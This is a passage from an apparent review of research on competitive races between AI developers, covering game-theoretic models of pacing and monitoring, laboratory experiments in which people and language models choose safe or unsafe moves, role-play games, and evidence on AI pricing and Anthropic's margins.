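If the rival will race anyway, a firm that holds back gives up growth of (1 − g)α. In the middle region both firms would therefore gain from pacing together, but neither wants to pace while the other races. This is the stag hunt described earlier. The paper gives an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is on the threshold with a small lead over a rival that never slows down. The firm earns 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it races at once and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up, a difference of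 1.5 percent, which is enough to keep the race going.

The regions reflect only the firms' own profits, so "only racing" means that the danger is low enough for the firms to accept. The public might judge it differently. Even when the hazard is high, the leader may race on if capability is already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

So far, the paper has assumed that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. It then adds a delay, L, between building a model and releasing it. Until release, the rival cannot see the model, which earns no profit and poses no danger. In the middle region, each firm can still promise to pace for as long as its rival appears to, and to race forever if it sees a breach. But a firm that breaks the promise now races unseen for a time L. It gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival can never close because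 both have the same top speed. A longer delay increases this lead and so weakens the threat to race forever.

Combining the paper's formula with the figures above, its discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard gives the longest delay that still allows pacing. This is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.27 at 0.75 and about 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, any delay still allows pacing. The units of time are arbitrary, so these numbers cannot be converted into months, but they show that firms need the quickest information where the danger is only just high enough for them to want restraint.

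The paper suggests shortening the delay by having an outside evaluator work inside each developer and report on unreleased models. It names METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as a candidate. Such reports would make pacing possible in more cases, but not certain, because a race between both firms also remains stable with any delay.

### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related problem in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until the rival learns of it, the firm that stopped first loses ground and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm may want to stop first, and both may race until a disaster occurs. If news travels quickly, the firms race only slightly past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information.

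In one numerical example, an endless race can sustain itself only if the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is more than 15 times the average time until disaster. Stopping is attractive even when the rival will probably not hear of it in time, because a firm that keeps racing in this example can expect to lose everything soon.

Faster news can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same date, but each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When news is slow, waiting for proof that its rival has stopped is dangerous, so a firm that trusts its rival enough stops as planned. When news is faster, waiting is less dangerous, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

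In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 times the average time until disaster, the two firms can stop together. If it is less than about 0.56 times that time, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. Between these values, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although a large one would help.

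### Copying the rivals that earn most

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever has earned more, instead of calculating what their rivals will do. A safe developer works at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it.

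In a short race the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. The average payoffs per round, measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs, are then as follows:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s. But when developers copy success, the behaviour that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row shows that safe development has this advantage when 1/2 > 3(1 − p)s/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

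If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are setback risks of about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more if all were safe. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 0.6 and the safe one gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 67 percent they form a stag hunt, because an unsafe developer then earns less than 0.5 even against a safe rival. A population that was already safe would then have no reason to change, but up to about 78 percent, unsafe development still spreads more easily when both kinds are present.

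Some of the simulated developers begin safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a short race this does not shift the thresholds, since one careful round puts them permanently behind an unsafe rival. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, these developers help limit unsafe work, and when outside monitoring is weak they do so better than developers that are always safe. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, knowing what a rival does helps only if there is time to respond before the rival's lead becomes decisive.

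Adding competitors widens the range of risks at which unsafe development spreads against the developers' collective interest, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer that wins. The thresholds stay the same if a setback also hurts rival developers, but the model leaves out harm to the public. If it counted that harm, safe development would also be the better outcome at risks below 33 percent.

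### Sharing the research itself

Developers could also reveal the findings that put them ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. All of them then work from one shared frontier, so extra speed no longer improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. Publication also removes the hazard externality, because a developer that speeds up now advances the whole industry and weighs all the added danger against the benefit of finishing earlier. The developers then choose the same pace on their own as they would under a common rule on speed, and the probability of catastrophe falls just as far.

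Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Developers publish late, which gives them a head start until they do. With Gan's assumed decisiveness, a six-month delay would multiply the publisher's odds against a rival by almost 1.6. Developers also withhold some research, which restores a private reason to speed up. And published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result also assumes that every developer publishes. A developer that could read everyone else's findings while hiding its own would gain an advantage, so someone would have to enforce publication.

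A leader might share more willingly if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons receive this help in return for a promise not to build them.

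Money would often fail to persuade a laggard to stop racing in cases where sharing technology works. A laggard that receives a single large payment can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its side of the deal.

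Whether a leader and a laggard can agree that the laggard will stay out of the race depends on the size of the gap between them. If small advances in AI bring little immediate benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out only if the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances bring more benefit, and being first to the final breakthrough is also very valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when neither side can fully check the other's conduct.

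The bargain depends on separating technology that is safe to share from technology that is not. Critics of the nuclear treaty worry that civilian assistance has helped spread weapons technology. The same problem could be serious in AI if a method that improves a harmless product also improves a dangerous model.

### Three kinds of information

Whether secrecy makes the race more dangerous depends on what developers keep secret.

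If developers published all their capability findings (results that make models stronger) at once, there would be no lead to compete for and the race would end. Publishing only some of the findings might instead reduce the lead. In Armstrong's model, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 takes half as many precautions, so partial openness could make the race more dangerous.

Safety findings are results that make a model of a given strength less dangerous. Sharing them should let each developer learn more from the same amount of safety work. Gan estimates what would happen if that work yielded 25 percent more knowledge. If developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because the danger is lower, racing developers would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, bringing the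 probability back up to 66 percent. This would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both limits in the table of stable outcomes, so firms would pace themselves at lower levels of danger.

The effect of revealing how far ahead a developer is depends on whether the developers have agreed to limit their pace. If they have no agreement, learning that the race is close and decisive encourages them all to cut corners on safety, but if they have one, the same information lets each check that the others are keeping to it. An evaluator could in principle report only whether a developer has exceeded the agreed pace, which would protect the agreement without telling rivals how close they are.

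## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

Models of a race rest on assumptions about how participants behave, such as that they work out the best reply to a rival or copy whoever earns most. Researchers can test these assumptions by having people compete for money. Economists have studied contests in the laboratory since at least the 1980s, mostly without AI in mind. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants in these contests often take bigger risks when this can improve their standing, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes more of the reward. Their risk-taking also depends on the rules of the contest, on gender and on whether they have won or lost before.

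A developer that trails in a winner-takes-all market would meet all three conditions. But few of these contests resemble a technology race, in which a risky choice both brings the finish closer and adds to a danger that builds up over time. One of the closest is Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment, in which participants raced repeatedly under uncertainty. More competition does not always mean more speed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite 2005 work by Aghion and others in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it.

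### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their own experiment, in which people chose between speed and safety. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds and players didn't know which would be the last.

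The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, and players who tied received 50 each. Both players also earned points in every round. In the table, Alpha's points come first.

| | Beta chooses Safe | Beta chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Alpha chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

After the race, a winner that had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tied each faced this risk, but losers did not, however many unsafe moves they had made.

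A five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent might go like this:

| Round | Alpha | Beta | Points in this round | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

Alpha wins by half a step and has 108.4 points with the prize. Three of its five moves were unsafe, so it has a 36 percent chance of losing everything, and its average score is about 69 points. Beta keeps its 6.6 points for certain. If Alpha had chosen Safe in round five, the two would have tied, each with a 24 percent risk of losing everything and an average of about 43 points. Alpha's last unsafe move therefore raised its own average score despite the added risk, and greatly reduced Beta's.

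### What the participants did

The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting it. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of moves after the first round were unsafe in both groups. At a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who played unsafely that often had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

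The researchers also expected people who like risk to make more unsafe moves. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often the participant played unsafely.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. Its members made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups. But this group played later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the level of risk had no significant effect on moves after the first round.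 So the experiment provides only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran regressions they had not planned in advance, using 2,888 choices by 338 people to estimate how the course of a race changes the odds of an unsafe move. A coefficient of b in these regressions multiplies the odds by e^b.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after a rival had made one. In the fullest version of the regression, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move in the previous round is 0.607 (p = 0.002, so chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about once in 500 experiments). For a player whose own last move was safe, this multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafely to about 65 percent.

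This result is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient is 0.282 and p is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often find the same habit of copying a rival's last move, which makes this result more believable.

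According to the title of their paper, falling behind leads to unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the fullest regression, each additional step of lead cuts the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

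After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and its rival chose Safe, the estimates add up to +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler version without such combinations, the effect of a lead is also slightly positive and not significant. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people inclined to make them will be common among the leaders, which can hide any calming effect of a lead.

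People who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later. The coefficient was 0.291 (p < 0.05) in the basic version and 0.217 (p < 0.1) in the fullest one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. They found the patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a repeat of the experiment should test these patterns as predictions.

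### What the rules decide in advance

The rules of this game make an unsafe move 50 percent faster, so participants' behaviour is not evidence that precautions slow a company down. An unsafe move also earns more points in every round, whatever the rival does. The experiment included no races without a rival, so the results don't show how many participants chose unsafe moves simply for the higher pay.

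The rules also determine whether unsafe play is a collective mistake. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. The table compares this with the expected score for two players who always choose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so the high rate of unsafe play in that group is not evidence that competition led people to act against their common interest. Competition much more plausibly had that effect in the other two groups.

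Even there, a player has a strong reason to make one unsafe move. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, that is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the move carries a risk of less than 7 percent and raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 103. As in Armstrong's model, the smallest lead always wins, whereas a real developer might not be able to win with one small shortcut.

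The biggest difference from the feared AI race is that a setback hurts only the player who wins, so a player can do better by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always chooses Unsafe. The other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, so it stays half a step behind. Over nine rounds, the loser can expect 16.6 points and the winner only 11.8. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that drops out still suffers from a catastrophe caused by others. If players shared the risk, they might be more careful because their unsafe moves could hurt someone else, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm. An experiment with a shared risk would be needed to find out.

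The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2. They were 28 years old on average and had no board, investors, staff or reputation to consider. Executives have far more to lose from a disaster and to gain from winning, so it is unclear whether they would act more or less safely. The tendency to answer one unsafe move with another is more likely to carry over to companies than the share of moves that were unsafe, which depends heavily on the points in the table.

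Participants could also see their rival's last move, points, risk and progress after every round. Real developers know much less about each other, and the experiment did not test what happens when players can hide their progress. It also had no customers, so it provides no evidence about prices.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most are small versions that their developers sell as cheaper and faster, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

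The table shows how often some of these models and the human participants chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every level. People hardly distinguished between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent.

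Individual people differed much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by the order of moves and the gap between the players, and found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, both beginning with safe moves by both players. A model can match the human average without behaving like a group of people. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, came within two percentage points of that average, but more than half of its races fitted none of the common patterns.

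When a model plays against a copy of itself, it is hard to tell whether it reacts to its rival. Claude Opus 5's moves seem to follow its opponent's closely, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the level of risk. Both copies play unsafely when the risk is low and safely when it is high, so each one's last move predicts the other's next move even if neither is reacting.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of its answers but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move in only 22 percent. Its behaviour also depended on the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with the same rules and payoffs.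 The seven models may not have been as confused, but these results are a reason to be cautious when interpreting any model's unsafe moves.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive was willing to take, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks, as measured by the gambles, made almost no difference. The models' rates of unsafe play therefore depend partly on how the experimenters described the company.

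Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Adding a player also changed the points for each move and the length of the instructions, and the experiment had no matching two-player races. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim to have measured the effect of group size by itself.

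A player's position in the race also had no consistent effect. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its moves when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the executive was described as bold, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because unsafe moves put players in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano, without a description, chose Unsafe about equally often in every position.

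*To regulate or not*, the simulation of copying developers described earlier, is based on the same kind of evolutionary theory as this game. At the game's main setting, the theory predicts 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. Neither people nor most of the AI models switch nearly so sharply. Real decision-makers may therefore respond to danger less abruptly than the thresholds in such theoretical models suggest.

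Language models are inexpensive to test and do not get tired, so researchers can use them to try out a game before paying people to play it, but they are a poor substitute for people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models as players in conflict games, warns that such experiments cannot replace experiments with human subjects, historical analysis or surveys of experts. The results are more useful for predicting how AI models would behave if a company let them make such choices, but only under similar instructions.

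### Role-played races

Role-playing games let participants make much more varied decisions than choosing between two buttons. The best-known example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given firmer rules a year later. There are usually four teams, representing for instance the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. He and his colleagues also built an online version, but they consider the board game's results more instructive.

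The three lead facilitators recorded what they learned from almost four years of games, starting in September 2020. Players can negotiate, form alliances and change their minds as the situation develops, and a government can step in. The models in the previous sections leave out these possibilities or reduce them to a single number. A game may therefore reveal a strategy, or a reason for an agreement to fail, that nobody had thought to include in a model.

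But the game cannot show that companies will race, because its designers give players that goal at the start. They also decide how fast the technology advances and how dangerous it is. A game that began with an American government leading an international agreement to pause would probably produce different behaviour. The facilitators who ran the games also recorded the lessons, drawing on their experience rather than comparing groups that played with and without competition. Role-playing is better suited to exploring what could happen in a race than to measuring how likely it is.

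## What prices show

The models and experiments described so far have no paying customers, so evidence about prices has to come from the market. In 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 percent in July, and Google scheduled a price doubling for its top models in December. Neither change alone shows whether developers are gaining the power to overcharge, because prices also change with costs and model quality.

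### How racing can raise or lower prices

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and the developer has to recover that cost from sales. In an invented example, training costs $1 billion, serving costs $1 per million tokens, and customers buy 500 trillion tokens before the model becomes obsolete. Training then adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens, so the developer breaks even at a price of $3. At that price, it keeps 67 percent of its revenue after paying serving costs but makes no profit.

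Racing can raise this break-even price without creating a monopoly. If two developers train equally good models and share the same customers, each sells only 250 million lots and must charge $5 per lot to break even. A single developer would also need to charge $5 if its model became obsolete in half the time. Once the models exist, competition pushes prices down, because each developer gains from any sale above $1 per lot. Close rivals can therefore drive the price below break-even for as long as investors cover the losses.

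A developer might accept such losses in the hope of recovering them later. If it loses $10 billion and has a one in four chance of being among a few survivors, survival must bring at least $40 billion in extra profit to make the gamble worthwhile. High fixed costs help the survivors by discouraging newcomers from entering when prices rise. Anthropic alone has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

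What a developer can charge also depends on the next best model:

premium over the next best model ≤ value of the better results + cost of switching.

If a developer's model gives a customer results worth $300 a month more than a rival's, and switching would cost the customer the equivalent of $50 a month, the developer can charge up to $350 a month more than the rival. This premium shrinks when rivals catch up or switching becomes easier. Open-weight models lower the price that the premium is added to, because many companies can host the same model and undercut one another.

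At least some customers can switch easily, and some are large enough to bargain. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that programmers can often try another model by changing one setting. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

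The price claim therefore needs evidence that markups, rather than list prices, are rising. If a model's serving cost doubles and the developer doubles its price, the percentage markup stays the same. If the developer instead cuts the price from $4 to $3 while the serving cost falls from $2 to $0.50, the share of revenue left after serving costs rises from 50 to 83 percent. Even that increase may only cover the cost of training. Stronger evidence would be profits that remain after all of a developer's costs and last for years because rivals cannot compete them away.

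### Four measures of the price

The list price is the price a developer advertises per million tokens. Developers charge separately for input, the text sent to a model, and output, the text it generates. The table takes prices for Google's models from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, those for OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 5.5 from Woolf's timeline, and those for the other Claude models from CafeF's *Điều Google làm khiến giá Gemini AI tăng gấp đôi* (2026). The OpenAI and Opus 5.5 prices date from September 2026.

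| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, from December 1 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Input and output prices leave out a charge that matters to programmers. When an AI agent works on a long task, it rereads the earlier conversation at every step, and AI developers charge a lower "cache" rate for this stored text. In September, Anthropic kept the input and output prices of Claude Fable 5.1 at its predecessor's level but cut the cache rate from $1 to $0.25. Woolf puts the saving for coding agents at 70 to 75 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's figure for typical workloads is about 25 percent.

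The average price paid depends on which models customers choose as well as what each model costs. It fell 39 percent between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which does not say who collected the data. Over the same month, paid token use rose 79 percent and spending rose only 8 percent. But customers also used two inexpensive Chinese models more, which lowers the average even if no developer changes a price. If half of all tokens cost $10 per million and half cost $1, the average is $5.50. If the cheaper tokens grow to 80 percent of the total, the average drops to $2.80.

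The same problem affects data from Vercel, a platform that passes requests on to many developers' models. Woolf cites Vercel's finding that a token cost on average 43.3 percent of what it had cost in April. But open models' share of Vercel's text rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If open models were free and closed models' prices had not changed, that shift alone would have cut the average to about 57 percent of its April level. Open models are not free to use, so the effect was smaller, but customers' switch to them could still explain much of the drop.

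Comparing the cheapest models that reach the same level of performance at different dates shows how the price of a fixed capability changes. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that this price fell 97 percent for the same amount of text, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports a similar claim by OpenAI that a task that cost $1 on leading models a year earlier cost about 6 cents on its GPT-5.6 Luna. This measure is the closest to what people usually mean by a falling price, but it is a poor guide to what customers pay if they always want the newest model.

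The cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reported second-hand in Under30CEO's *Gemini API Pricing*, Gemini 4 Argon wrote about 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra about 27,000. With those figures and the reported totals, the average bill can be split into the cost of output and the cost of everything else, presumably mostly input, which is the total minus the cost of output.

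| | Gemini 4 Argon, December price | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $20 | $50 |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 |
| Cost of output | $1.24 | $1.35 |
| Cost of everything else | $2.74 | $1.91 |
| **Total per task** | **$3.98** | **$3.26** |

Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Argon's, but the task costs 18 percent less on Astra. At Argon's introductory price, the task was cheaper on Argon, at $1.99.

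Google's own models show the same effect. Vals AI, another testing company, found in November that an average test cost $10.51 on Gemini 4 Carbon and $7.40 on Gemini 4 Neon, although Neon's tokens cost 50 percent more at the time. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 68.8 percent for Carbon and 69.2 percent for Neon, according to CafeF, which reported the results. At the December price, the same test on Carbon would cost about $21, more than the $17.94 it cost on Claude Fable 5.2, whose tokens are twice as expensive as Carbon's.

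### Price changes in 2026

Some prices rose in the first half of the year. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June at the same price as GPT-5.5, $5 for input and $30 for output, according to Woolf.

Developers also replaced some flat subscriptions with metering, in which customers pay for what they use. *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (oaoage, 2026), a log of price changes based on the developers' pages, records that Google removed its coding tool Gemini CLI from its subscriptions in June but kept it available to customers who pay by the token. OpenAI began selling business customers access to its coding tool Codex by the token, without a monthly fee, in April, but closed this option to new customers on its Business plan in June.

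The large cuts began on July 30, when OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. The table shows input and output prices from Woolf's timeline. For a new model, the earlier price is the price of the model it replaced.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
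| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

Anthropic also cancelled a price increase. It had launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price of $2 and $10 and planned to raise this to $3 and $15 on September 1. On August 10, eleven days after OpenAI's first cuts, it made the introductory price permanent.

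Google's increase was the end of another introductory offer. Google Cloud's price page listed $4 and $20 as the price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon from December 1, and until then Google gave customers half their money back as credit. CafeF reported on December 1 that the higher price had taken effect, which matches Google's schedule. An invoice or a price page from after that date would be firmer proof, because developers sometimes cancel planned increases, as Anthropic did.

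Carbon had been available to developers for only three weeks when Google doubled its price, so the increase did not change a long-standing price. Google also plans to double the prices of three smaller models, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, on January 1, 2027, to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. They will then cost as much as the older Gemini 3.5 Flash for input and less for output. The earlier Gemini 3 Flash costs only $0.50 for input, so the price of the Flash line has risen over a longer period.

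Halving the use included in a subscription doubles the price of each unit, even if the monthly fee stays the same. In October, Google restricted free users to its most basic model, and OpenAI halved the use included for new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to ynet's *יש לכם מנוי בסיסי או חינמי בג'מיני*. According to oaoage, OpenAI withdrew its reduction on October 29 and doubled the included use of Codex and another work tool in its $100 and $500 plans.

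### Anthropic's rising markup

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware used the filing to calculate what the company keeps from its sales:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
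| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Share of revenue kept after serving customers | 12% | 85% |
| Share kept after paying for partners and marketing as well | 2% | 66% |

Anthropic's revenue rose from 1.1 to 6.8 times the cost of serving customers, so its average price grew about sixfold relative to that cost. The number of tokens sold doesn't affect this result, because it changes revenue and serving cost in the same proportion. List prices did not rise nearly that much, so most of the change must have come from lower serving costs. Anthropic passed on some of the savings to its customers and kept the rest.

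This is evidence of pricing power, if the test is a rising markup. Anthropic came close to the 90 percent that Gavin Baker associated with a market of two or three dominant developers, although it still had several strong competitors.

The sequence also resembles the one people fear, in which a developer sells below cost and later charges a high markup. In 2024 Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar that customers paid. But its markup rose while its main rivals stayed in the market and the price of a given capability fell.

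The markup on total cost was much smaller. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, even though it made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter. Adjusted results leave out the cost of paying employees in shares, so the two quarters are not fully comparable. Anthropic spends most of what it keeps after serving its customers on training and research, as in the invented example of a developer that keeps 67 percent and makes no profit.

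AI developers' margins also depend on which costs are deducted. Before Anthropic's accounts became public, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) estimated the company's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. Deducting all the computing costs in the filing, including those for research, leaves 45 percent of revenue for the half-year. Both figures are consistent with the 85 percent margin, which deducts only the cost of computing that serves paying customers.

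Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its total computing cost in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. The computing cost includes research, so the ratio cannot show whether the markup on serving customers also fell.

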